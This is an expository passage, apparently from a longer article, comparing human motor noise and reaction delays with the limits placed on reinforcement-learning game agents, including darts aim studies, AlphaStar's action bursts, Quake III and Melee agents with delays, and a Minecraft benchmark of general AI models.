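Here Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ is its density. The best margin is about 120 milliseconds when the scatter is 50 milliseconds, 210 when it is 100, and 350 when it is 200. With a scatter of 100 milliseconds, aiming exactly at the target time would average 48 points a press, and aiming 210 milliseconds early would average 89.

In a timing task run by Ota and colleagues, participants pressed too close to the edge when the payoff was asymmetric. One participant earned 7,296 points in 100 presses and could have earned 8,705 with the same scatter by pressing earlier. When the payoff was symmetric, participants correctly aimed for the middle. Ota and colleagues changed the payoff but not the participants' timing noise. Participants received no money for their points, which may have made them bolder. Even so, an agent that learned the best policy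 under the same noise would have kept further from the edge.

*The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026) tested whether people respond to noise that exists only in their feedback. The 120 participants looked quickly at a bar with a rewarded half and a penalised half. Both the reward and the penalty grew towards the centre, and the penalty was twice as large. After 300 trials with accurate feedback, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees to the reported eye positions or scores. Participants moved their aim away from the penalty by an average of 0.09 degrees, about a third of the 0.24 to 0.28 degrees warranted by the apparent scatter.

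The block without added noise in the feedback served as the control, but it always came first, so practice may explain some of the shift. The participants also knew that the second block calculated their eye position differently, which gave them a reason to blame the equipment for the larger errors. Their true scores rose in the noisy block because many had been aiming too close to the penalty before, and the false feedback moved them nearer to the best aim for their actual noise.

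Knowing more about their own scatter does not necessarily help people choose better aims. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people who were shown their own motor uncertainty kept choosing poor aims. Wolf and colleagues found that people chose best when they saw their score after every movement, which is the same information a reinforcement learning agent gets.

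### Darts

In darts, the best place to aim can move far across the board as throws become noisier. The treble 20 is worth the most, 60 points, but it lies between the 1 and the 5. The treble 19 is worth 57 and lies between the 3 and the 7. In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor calculated the average score for every possible aim, assuming that throws follow a normal distribution around the point aimed at.

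According to The Conversation's summary, players accurate to within 5 mm should aim for the treble 20, and those accurate to within 25 mm for the treble 19. At 60 mm, the best aim is a little below and to the left of the centre. A poor player who aims for the treble 20 averages 10.2 points, fewer than the 12.8 from throwing at random, presumably because random throws in this calculation always hit the board.

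Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, repeated the analysis and found that the best aim switches from treble 20 to treble 19 at a standard deviation of 16 mm. *Analysing the standard dartboard*, a blog post that reproduces the original method, puts the switch at about 17 mm. After this jump across the board, the best aim drifts towards the bullseye as the scatter increases.

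Füllgraf and Gemmer also varied the shape of the scatter. If throws scatter twice as widely sideways as vertically, the switch comes at standard deviations of 18 mm sideways and 9 mm vertically. If they scatter twice as widely vertically, it comes at 18 mm sideways and 36 mm vertically. The sideways scatter is nearly the same at every switch because a dart that strays sideways from the treble 20 lands in the 1 or the 5, whereas one that strays up or down usually still hits the 20. Two players with equally large errors can therefore need different strategies if their errors go in different directions.

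Changing aim recovers few of the lost points. At a scatter of 25 mm, the best possible average is 15.8 points per dart, about 44 fewer than a player with perfect control would score. Switching away from the treble 20 gains at most 2.5 points per dart at any level of scatter. In the terms of the earlier analysis, the relearning gain is much smaller than the execution cost, even though the new target is on the opposite side of the board.

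These calculations describe what players should do. In practice, most players aim for the treble 20 whatever their skill, according to Tibshirani and colleagues. One reason may be that they would gain little by aiming elsewhere. At a scatter of 25 mm, individual scores have a standard deviation of 12.7 points, so a player would need roughly 200 throws at each target to notice a difference of 2.5 points in average score. People who adjust their aim well in a laboratory task may fail to do so when the feedback is this noisy.

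### Simulated arms and noisy evidence

Fischer and colleagues tested whether an agent with human-like motor noise would learn to move like a person. They simulated a right arm with simplified muscles and seven movable joint axes from shoulder to wrist. The motor commands included signal-dependent noise at a level of 0.103 and constant noise at 0.185. The agent learned by reinforcement to touch targets with its index finger, and its only goal was to take as little time as possible. Because random movements almost never hit a small target, the researchers began with targets 60 cm across and shrank them to less than 2 cm as the agent improved.

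The trained arm then made 6,500 movements between targets arranged in a circle, with difficulties from 1 to 4 bits, and all of them succeeded. The median movement time increased linearly with difficulty, as Fitts's law predicts, with an R² of 0.9986. The arm's speed followed the bell-shaped curve typical of human reaches, and movements towards small targets ended with a longer phase of corrections.

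The second test was the two-thirds power law, which says that people slow down in tight curves when they draw or write. If ρ is the radius of the curve, the speed is:

v = kρ^(1−β), with β ≈ 2/3

Movement along a curve with eight times the radius is about twice as fast. When the simulated finger traced an ellipse as fast as it could for a minute, the best-fitting β was 0.65, which explained 71% of the variation. The finger flattened one part of the ellipse.

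Fischer and colleagues conclude that motor noise and an incentive to save time are enough to produce both Fitts's law and the power law in a realistic arm. They do not report training an arm without noise, so their results don't show whether the noise was necessary. Fitts's law can arise from repeated corrections alone, and other researchers have attributed the power law to smooth planning, the properties of muscles or the geometry of the joints. A control without motor noise would need careful design, because the learning algorithm chose its actions partly at random during training, and an agent can become cautious because of its own exploration, as in the cliff example.

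A simulated arm that moves like a person's may still learn differently. Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*, simulated reaches in which the agent saw its hand on the wrong side of the target, as if in a mirror. People get worse at first under these conditions, because they correct a perceived error to the left by moving right, which takes the hand further from the target. Agents of three standard types kept improving. The mirror changed only where the hand appeared to be, while the reward still depended on its true position, so the mirror did not mislead agents that learned from the reward alone. The researchers reproduced the human pattern by changing the learning rule to use the observed error, information that adding noise to the agents' movements would not have supplied.

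Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) included a noise-free control in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, though their noise was in what the agent saw. An agent watched a cloud of dots, some drifting left or right together and the rest moving at random, and had to report the direction. It answered with a simulated eye movement in one version and by steering a two-jointed arm in the other. Because any single moment of motion is unreliable, a good decision-maker adds up evidence over time before answering.

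The agents learned to do this. Like monkeys and people, they answered faster and more accurately when more of the dots moved together, and they sometimes changed their decisions, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. The researchers could also adjust the agents' balance between speed and accuracy with one training setting, the discount rate, which determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Agents trained to give later rewards more weight waited longer and made fewer mistakes.

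An ideal observer that used only one moment of motion would be right 80.3% of the time. The trained agents beat this figure, but on average, agents trained only on dots that all moved together did not. Their training had no noise to make waiting for more evidence worthwhile, so they had not learned to wait. A second control removed the network's recurrence, the connections that carry information from one moment to the next. Without this memory, the agents could not benefit from waiting and appeared to answer from a single extreme moment of motion.

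Sticky actions give an agent no such reason to wait. Watching the screen for longer averages out noise in what the agent sees, but it does not make the next change of input more likely to take effect on time. Agents trained with sticky actions would probably leave wider margins, as people do near a penalty, without becoming more deliberate.

### How sticky actions differ from a human hand

At the usual stickiness of 0.25, the timing error has a standard deviation of 11 milliseconds. Ota and colleagues' button-pressing task allows a rough comparison with humans. If the presses were normally distributed, the participant who could have earned 8,705 points in 100 presses must have had a standard deviation of about 120 milliseconds, roughly eleven times as large. But this is one person estimating an interval of 2.3 seconds without a clock, and a player who can watch a ball approach should do considerably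 better.

The best time to aim for also depends on the shape of the error. Because sticky actions only delay an input, an agent does best to act on the first frame of a timing window. Ota and colleagues found that people's presses were normally distributed, falling both before and after the intended time, so a person has to aim near the middle of the window. The table gives the chance of hitting a window in each case.

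| Timing error | One-frame window | Two frames | Three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions at 0.25 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| Normal scatter of 11 ms | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| Normal scatter of 120 ms | 6% | 11% | 17% |

This difference remains at higher stickiness. A standard deviation of 120 milliseconds requires a stickiness of about 0.87, which delays each new input by 112 milliseconds on average. But 13% of inputs would still take effect on the intended frame, more than twice the share for a person with the same standard deviation.

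Human noise also depends on how a person moves, so someone who needs more accuracy can usually get it by moving more slowly or gently. Effort doesn't change the noise from sticky actions, because a light tap and a violent jerk of the joystick are the same input to an Atari game.

Sticky repeats are independent of one another, so one late input does not help predict the next, but a person's aim can depend on earlier attempts. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, people who received only summary feedback stayed closer than usual to the penalty region on the trial after landing in it, then returned to their average over several trials, even with no feedback in between. People who saw the result of every trial returned at once. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* cites earlier evidence that people adjust their aim from one attempt to the next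 even when nothing has disturbed the movement. Ota and colleagues found that people corrected more after a press that scored nothing than after an equally large error that still earned points.

A long precise sequence can be much easier when errors are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose a player hits 75% of one-frame windows overall, but hits every window in half of their games and only 50% in the other half. Their chance of hitting ten in a row is about 50%, compared with under 6% if each press independently had a 75% chance. Such a player might reasonably keep trying a precise plan that an agent facing sticky actions should abandon.

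Practice makes people more accurate, although *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* notes that it never eliminates error. The improvement may also be specific to the task. In *Effect of juggling expertise on pointing performance in peripheral vision*, expert jugglers, chosen because they moved more consistently than beginners when juggling, were no more consistent at pointing to targets in their peripheral vision, which neither group had practised. A game's stickiness, by contrast, stays the same however long an agent trains, and the agent can improve only by finding plans that are less exposed to it. Stickiness also stays the same throughout a session, so it has no equivalent of human fatigue.

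## Game agents with limits on speed and accuracy

Developers who want fair matches between game agents and people have usually limited the agents' speed, either by capping the number of actions an agent can take in a given period or by adding a reaction delay. Neither limit adds random error. An agent held to 300 actions a minute can still take five a second, each on exactly the right frame and aimed at exactly the right spot. It can also control dozens of characters at once, as long as its commands fit under the cap. A fixed delay does not reduce precision either, because an agent can allow for it by acting earlier.

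The effect of a cap also depends on the period over which it is measured. Under a cap of 600 actions a minute, measured over five-second periods, an agent can take 50 actions in each period. Unless a second cap covers shorter periods, it can take all 50 in one second during a battle.

### AlphaStar's bursts of exact actions

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, winning all five games against each. DeepMind had limited how quickly the agent could react and how many actions it could take, and described its speed as similar to a human's. Many players disagreed. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines the dispute using recordings of the games.

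AlphaStar's action counts were lower than MaNa's in their second game, which seems to support DeepMind, but the two players' peaks involved different kinds of actions. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa 270. Over their busiest five seconds, they reached rates of 495 and 615 a minute. MaNa's peak came early, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either any new orders. AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably decided the game, when it was moving units individually, picking out vulnerable targets and timing special abilities.

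Korzekwa therefore counted actions in combat separately, using 15 recordings of games between human professionals. Their peak rates over five seconds often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, but were mostly between 200 and 350 during it. He was not confident that any of them had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat without repeated clicks or base management inflating the count. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times, with no wasted or misplaced commands. One human professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215. The exact figures are uncertain, because Korzekwa judged by eye which periods counted as combat and the software's timings were sometimes a few seconds out, but the gap between AlphaStar and the professionals is still large.

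AlphaStar was accurate because it specified units and coordinates directly instead of moving a mouse. People take longer to hit smaller targets, as Fitts's law describes, but for AlphaStar a command to one small unit in a crowd used one action, like any other command. A cap on actions therefore cannot reproduce the human trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is hard to prove. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that human players are slow mainly because they have to work out what to do, and that an AI with human-like mouse control would play in much the same "inhuman" way. Adding random noise to AlphaStar's clicks without changing its speed would have helped settle the question.

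A different restriction, a limited camera view, may have changed AlphaStar's strategy. In its first ten games, the agent could see every visible part of the map at once, whereas people see one screenful at a time. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in January 2019. Korzekwa noticed that this version seemed less willing to split its army, which would be a sensible response to a narrower view. However, it had received only half as much training as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Agents with that amount of training had lost 94% of their practice games against the December agents, so the shorter training could explain much of the difference.

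Later in 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in ordinary online matches with a camera and a tighter limit on its actions, which it set after consulting professionals. In recordings of opponents that players believed to be AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of up to 380 actions a minute, none of them in combat. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that the agent finished in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players. *Take That, Humans!* says that it played under restrictions that mimic human limits. AlphaStar therefore did not need its bursts of superhuman control to beat almost everyone. Before the final results came out, Korzekwa estimated that it would not have been the favourite in a rematch against TLO.

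These results do not show how the tighter cap affected AlphaStar's strategy, because the camera changed at the same time. Any resemblance to human strategy may also come from AlphaStar's training. According to DeepMind (2019), it learned its basic strategies by imitating recorded human games before it began playing against other agents.

### Reducing the accuracy of Quake III agents

DeepMind came closer to a direct test of accuracy with agents for Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how they were trained to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. Players steal the other team's flag and can "tag" opponents with a pointing gadget to send them back to their base. The map changed with every match, so the agents could not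 "just memorise a sequence of actions", as Czarnecki was quoted in an NDTV report.

The agents hit with 80% of their tagging attempts and people with 48%. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers interfered with the trained agents' ability to fire until their accuracy was close to the human level, then had them play against a team of scripted bots. The agents won less often than before but still more often than people did, although their average lead in flag captures was similar to people's. The handicapped agents did not play against people.

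The researchers did not retrain the agents, so the fall in win rate reflects worse execution of the same strategy. The agents had no chance to learn to avoid fights or to get closer before firing. The experiment therefore cannot show whether lower accuracy would have changed their strategy.

Matching the agents' overall accuracy to people's may also have been too harsh. People made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, and the agents only 0.5%. The agents saw a coarse image of 84 by 84 pixels, and could turn sideways by only two fixed amounts and tilt their view by only one, so they made nearly all their tags at close range, where aiming is easier. People's 48% accuracy included more long shots, so the gap at equal distances was probably smaller. The coarse controls limited the agents' precision throughout training, and may be part of why they learned to fight at close range,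 though the low-resolution image would have had the same effect.

The agents also reacted faster. On average, they attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for people. Their successful tags took 233 milliseconds on average, and people's took 627. The researchers lengthened the agents' average time to a successful tag by interfering with firing. The agents' win rate did not change as that average rose to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85% at 448, which is still much faster than the human average.

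Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, later applied a speed limit during training. Their agents saw everything 267 milliseconds late and could learn to allow for the delay. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Testers who were looking for weaknesses won 30%. In 2018, after twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers had won 25% of their games on changing maps against agents without the delay. If the conditions were similar, the delay made little difference to the testers' chances.

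The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, so their advantage did not come mainly from tagging. The researchers did not report whether the delay changed the agents' play, and they did not train any agents with reduced accuracy.

The testers got their best result in 2018 with a strategy that relied little on speed or accuracy. When the map stayed the same, they studied the routes the agents preferred, drew their own maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently.

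### Super Smash Bros. agents with a reaction delay

Reactions matter more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. Earlier agents without a delay had beaten professionals. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) used a queue to delay each of the agent's actions by a fixed number of decisions. They treated 15 frames, or 250 milliseconds, as an average human reaction time and 12 frames as the shortest plausible one.

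With standard training, agents learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards as the delay grew, even against the game's built-in opponent. Firoiu and colleagues tested delays of up to 333 milliseconds in six Atari games. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that longer delays reduce the highest total reward an agent can achieve, so some fall in scores is unsurprising. But in a deterministic game, a player that predicted perfectly could lose very little. If the Atari runs had no added noise, much of the loss was probably because the delay made it harder for the agents to learn.

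The delay makes learning harder because the best action depends on both the current state of the game and the actions still in the queue. With 18 possible actions and a delay of five decisions, there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, possible queues for every state. In Melee, the agent may be unable to predict whether its character will be jumping, attacking or stunned when the next command arrives.

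Firoiu and colleagues added a network that predicts the effect of the queued actions. Let s₀ be the latest state the agent has seen, a₀ the oldest action in the queue, and P the prediction network. The network works forward one action at a time:

s₁ = P(s₀, a₀), s₂ = P(s₁, a₁), and so on

After d predictions, the agent has estimated the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state. In matches between delayed agents, those that predicted the full delay beat those that predicted half or none of it by a wide margin. Against the built-in opponent, which is easy to exploit, they did slightly worse because the extra network slowed their training.

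The researchers then tested three agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom.

| Reaction delay | Prediction | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames (200 ms) | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | Full | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 frames (233 ms) | Full | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The agents with prediction won five of their 15 games, and the agent without it won none of its six. If all three agents had been equally good, there would still have been about a 15% chance that all five wins went to the agents with prediction. The matches between agents are therefore better evidence that prediction recovered much of the lost performance.

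Firoiu and colleagues suggested that human limits might lead agents to use "more interesting and relatable strategies". They did not test this. They reported rewards, wins and losses, but did not compare how agents with and without a delay moved, attacked or took risks.

The delay probably discouraged moves that depend on instant reactions, but it did not make the agents less precise, because each command took effect after exactly the same number of frames. The agents that faced Professor Pro could make 1,800 decisions a minute, whereas StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute. These agents also received positions and speeds as exact numbers, as did StarCraft II agents and OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, so they never had to judge a distance by eye.

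### Why noise costs more when reactions are slow

Combining noise with a delay restricts an agent more than either does alone, because an agent with only a delay can plan ahead and one with only noise can correct its errors almost at once.

Suppose an agent is trying to keep a character on a line. Let x(t) be the character's distance from the line at frame t, w(t) a random error with mean zero and variance s², and u(t) the agent's correction. Then:

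x(t + 1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t)

The agent cancels every error exactly d frames later, so u(t) = −w(t − d). The older errors have gone, and only the latest d remain:

x(t + 1) = w(t) + w(t − 1) + … + w(t − d + 1)

Because the errors are independent, their variances add up to d·s². The typical distance from the line, measured by the standard deviation, is s√d.

If s is one pixel, a delay of one frame leaves a typical error of one pixel. A delay of 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, leaves a typical error of about 3.5 pixels (√12). An agent that never corrected its errors would typically be 60 pixels off after a minute. A fast agent can therefore remove most of the effect of such noise. Without noise, s is zero, so the error is zero whatever the delay.

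This result assumes that the agent measures and cancels each error perfectly, has no warning of future errors, and faces errors that neither grow nor fade on their own. If an uncorrected error grew by 10% every frame, as it might when balancing a pole, a 12-frame delay would leave about 6.5 times the error of a one-frame delay. If errors did not grow but all pointed the same way, the ratio would be 12.

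Fast reactions protect an agent from sticky actions only if it can correct the resulting errors. An agent that drifts off a line can steer back, but fast reactions don't help if it misses a one-frame timing window and a single late press is fatal.

Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, use the same equation to study human control. They also limit the precision of the controls to R bits per time step, which allows 2^R different settings. With a total delay of T steps and random errors of variance 1, their lower limit on the average squared error is:

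T + 1/(2^(2R) − 1), for T of zero or more

The first term matches the d·s² above, so no method of correction can do better under these assumptions. For the worst possible sequence of errors, each no larger than 1, the corresponding limit on the error itself is T + 1/(2^R − 1). In both formulas, delay and coarse control contribute separate amounts, so improving one does not reduce the error from the other.

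### People at a steering wheel

Nakahira and colleagues tested this on four people, who used a gaming wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. In some trials, the wheel took effect up to 0.4 seconds late, or the players could see up to 0.8 seconds of the trail ahead. In others, the wheel had between two and 128 settings. When the researchers combined the two limits, the error was about the sum of the errors from each limit alone, after allowing for the players' own error. This agrees with the worst-case formula, though four people are a small sample.

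*WheelCon* (Liu, Nakahira and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the steering game, reports more detailed results for one person. The player's error stayed roughly constant as the researchers shortened the view ahead from 1 second to 0.3 seconds. It then rose roughly linearly as they removed the remaining view and began to delay what the player saw. This suggests that the player needed about 0.3 seconds to see a bend and respond. The error also rose linearly as the researchers delayed the effect of the wheel by up to 0.75 seconds.

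The calculation for independent errors predicts that the error grows with the square root of the delay, so four times the delay should only double the error. The result probably differs because the trail ran steadily in one direction before switching abruptly to the other. A player who responded late kept drifting off in the same direction, and these errors add up in proportion to the delay. A trail that shifted independently on every frame would test the square-root prediction better.

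Liu and colleagues also found that finer steering reduced the player's error only up to about five bits, or 32 settings. Beyond that, the player's own limits presumably mattered more than the wheel's resolution. An agent with perfect control could keep benefiting from finer settings.

### Models that are too slow for the game

General-purpose AI models can be too slow for real-time games, which is the opposite of AlphaStar's problem. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in November 2026 on Minecraft, an open-world game about exploring, building and surviving. In the main test, the models saw screenshots and used a keyboard and mouse while the game kept running. Each call to a model took 14 to 45 seconds on average, and monsters could attack the idle character during that time. None of the models completed any of the 29 tasks in the default set, and their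 average scores ranged from 7 to 17 out of 100.

To separate slowness from other weaknesses, the researchers repeated the tasks with the game paused during each call. They also replaced the screenshots, keyboard and mouse with a text description of the game and simple commands such as moving to a place or crafting an item. The table shows average scores on eight survival tasks, with one run per task in each condition.

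| Model | Screen, game running | Screen, game paused | Text and commands, game running | Text and commands, game paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 75.7 |

With screenshots, pausing the game cut deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time but raised the average score by only about 4 points, and no model completed a survival task. With text and commands, the same pause raised the average by 27 points. Slowness was holding the models back, but removing it helped much more once they could see and act reliably. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret because it often gave up with most of its time unused.

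Xie and colleagues also compared keyboard-and-mouse control with simple commands. They paused the game and gave the models its state as text, so neither time pressure nor errors in reading the screen can explain the differences. Commands raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 38.6 to 81.0, DeepSeek's from 42.2 to 70.5 and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.7 to 75.7, while GLM's stayed at about 45. Three of the models had trouble turning a plan into the right movements even with unlimited time, so precision is a separate limit from speed.

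Sticky actions would hardly affect these models' reaction times, because they would add an average delay of a few milliseconds and the models already leave many seconds between actions. A cap on the number of decisions might not restrict them either. When the researchers supplied ready-made routines for finding paths, gathering materials and fighting, the same models averaged between 81 and 99 on the survival tasks with the game running. A single call to a routine could carry out a long series of actions at full speed, without waiting for the model's next decision.

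## Do noisy agents behave more like people?

An agent can react as slowly as a person and miss as often but still play in a way no person would. Researchers test how human an agent's play is either by showing people recordings and asking which players seem human, or by measuring details of play, such as the length of each button press, and comparing them with those of human players. Most of the agents tested had several human-like limits at once, which makes it hard to tell what noise contributed.

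### Mario agents with errors, delays and fatigue

*Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints* (Katayose, 2016) describes agents that Nobuto Fujii and others developed for Infinite Mario Bros., an imitation of Nintendo's Super Mario World. The researchers imposed limits that human players have and let the agents work out how to play within them, rather than programming human-like habits directly.

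The agent observed the character's position with normally distributed random error added, to imitate errors of perception and control. It saw the game as it had been several hundred milliseconds earlier, to imitate delay, and lost reward whenever it changed keys, to imitate fatigue. It also acted at random more often in situations where it had failed repeatedly, as a person might try something new.

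These agents used Q-learning. The researchers also limited A*, a method that searches for the shortest route to a goal, in similar ways. Because A* does not learn from rewards, they represented fatigue by forbidding rapid key changes and left out the rule about repeated failure.

Twenty people aged 20 to 24 compared pairs of clips, each about ten seconds long, including clips of a human beginner, an intermediate player and an expert. The Q-learning agent scored 0.66 for human-likeness with all the limits and 0.29 without them. This difference was not statistically significant, though the limits did make a significant difference for A*. Judges commented that the limited Q-learning agent seemed to flinch and jumped higher than it needed to.

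The same agent also scored higher than all three human players, and its lead over the beginner and the expert was significant. Since real people scored lower than an agent, the judges were evidently rating how human the play seemed to them. In a follow-up with another Nintendo game, judges became less sure that a player was human as the player's skill rose, and the most skilful clip showed a Japanese speed record. A handicap could therefore raise an agent's rating just by making it play worse.

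The study did not test noise separately from delay, and its noise affected only what the agent saw. Katayose mentions slips in operating the controls as a reason for including noise, but the noise never replaced the key the agent chose with another, which sticky actions can do.

Morita and Hosobe tried the same limits on DQN in *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network* (2023). *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, a review by Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), describes one of these limits, "fluctuation", as errors in operation. In the experiment, however, fluctuation was random noise in the screen image, so this was again noise in perception. Morita and Hosobe also introduced "confusion", which raised the delay from four frames to six and increased the image noise when many objects surrounded Mario.

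Ten experienced Mario players aged 19 to 23 watched one clip of each player, about 20 seconds long. They rated each clip from 1 to 7 for human-likeness and for skill.

| Player | Human-likeness | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no limits | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning, limits | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Q-learning, limits and confusion | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| DQN, no limits | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| DQN, limits | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| DQN, limits and confusion | 4.3 | 4.7 |
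| Person | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The basic limits raised both agents' human-likeness ratings by about 1.6 points. Lower skill does not fully explain this, because DQN with confusion seemed more skilful than the person and still had the highest human-likeness rating of any agent. Confusion raised DQN's rating by a point but lowered the Q-learning agent's by 0.4. That drop is four points in total across ten judges and could easily be chance. Confusion also changed noise and delay together, so it does not show their separate effects either.

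Before this test, Morita and Hosobe watched the agents themselves and noticed what looks like a change of strategy. Agents without limits dodged at the last moment, while those with limits jumped with room to spare and waited when there were many enemies, much as people aim away from a penalty. But the researchers knew which agent they were watching, and a delay could produce the same caution as noise.

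Kubo (2026), in *Game AI with Human-like Behavior Based on the Sarsa(λ) Algorithm*, used four agents in FightingICE, a fighting game that gives agents information at least 15 frames late. All four therefore appear to have had the same delay, but only two had the other limits: a 20% chance of noise in the observed state, a penalty for changing keys, and more exploration after five failures in a row. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing noise separately from delay, though the noise was still combined with two other changes.

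Eleven judges instead rated plain Q-learning, without the extra limits, as the most human-like, and thought it attacked like an eager beginner. Sarsa(λ) with the limits came second. Several judges complained that Q-learning with the limits reacted too fast to jump attacks, although its information was at least a quarter of a second old. Kubo suggests that the opponent kept repeating one attack, so the agent learned to repeat one counter. An agent that can predict an attack doesn't need to react to it, so its reflexes will seem superhuman to a spectator.

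Pixel-perfect aim gives bots away in shooting games, but Świechowski and Ślęzak report that removing it often leaves them too weak to be believable. They also trained a neural network on recorded data to tell people from bots in a tactical war game. It achieved an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means it caught every case without false alarms. Such a network might detect an agent that fools ten people for 20 seconds.

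### Lunar Lander partners with human limits

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. They modified Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They aim to train an agent that can run the main engine while a person it has never played with runs the side thrusters. Practice with real people is expensive, so they built simulated partners with human limits.

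A partner sees the game about 80 to 110 milliseconds late, and its inputs take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to take effect. After starting an input, it cannot start another for a refractory period that averages 120 to 150 milliseconds. Each input lasts at least 80 milliseconds. Every partner has its own average delays, and the delays vary from one input to the next. They follow a normal distribution with an added exponential tail, so a few are much longer than usual, as with human reaction times. Under the published settings, the total delay between an event and the partner's response has a standard deviation of about 35 milliseconds, three times that of sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25.

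Partners also fail to detect small changes. Under Weber's law, the smallest change a person can detect is a fixed proportion of the starting value. A partner with a 9% threshold that last registered a speed of 1.0 detects no change until the speed reaches 1.09 or 0.91. Slow changes add up until they cross the threshold. The thresholds for tilt are roughly 2.6 to 4.6 degrees, and smaller when the craft is nearly upright, because people judge angles better there.

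The researchers trained 45 such partners for the teaming agent to practise with. To find out whether the limits made play more human, they asked 20 people who were new to the game to play ten rounds alone. Then 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents played the same rounds, also alone. The researchers calculated 22 features of each player's behaviour and compared the groups using the energy distance:

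D(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are two random members of one group, Y and Y′ are two random members of the other, and E is an average. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the variation within each group. Identical groups have a distance of zero.

The constrained agents were 4.12 from the people, and the unconstrained agents 7.41. When the researchers repeatedly split the 20 people into two halves, the halves were typically 1.19 apart, and 95% of the splits gave a distance between 0.57 and 3.03. The constrained agents were therefore closer to people but still distinguishable from them. Some of the averages show where the differences lay:

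| Feature | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Bursts of direction changes per second | 0.43 | 1.39 | 9.73 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Time with no control in use | 45% | 31% | 45% |
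| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

The constrained agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features by each of three measures, though not always the same 15. All three measures agreed on 17 features, with the constrained agents closer on 12 and the unconstrained agents closer on five. Some of the resemblance follows directly from the rules, since an agent that must hold each input for 80 milliseconds and then wait will press less often and for longer. The similarity in how rounds ended is more informative, because no rule concerned landings. Of all the features, final tilt showed the most overlap between the constrained agents and people.

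Skill may also explain part of this. The people were beginners who often crashed, while the unconstrained agents were experts. Simmons and colleagues did not compare the people with an unconstrained agent that had stopped training early, at a score of around 100. Such an agent might also have landed more like a beginner, though it would probably still have pressed the keys at an inhuman rate.

The constrained agents corrected a tilt faster than people and slightly faster than the unconstrained agents, even though their delays averaged at least 140 milliseconds. They must often have been responding to something that happened before the tilt reached the point where timing began. They may have used the speed of rotation, which the thresholds did not cover. Simmons and colleagues point out that an agent could use this speed to work out the tilt that the thresholds were meant to hide.

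The experiment does not separate noise from delay. The researchers added and removed the limits together, and the only random part of carrying out an input was its timing, so no partner ever pressed the wrong thruster by accident.

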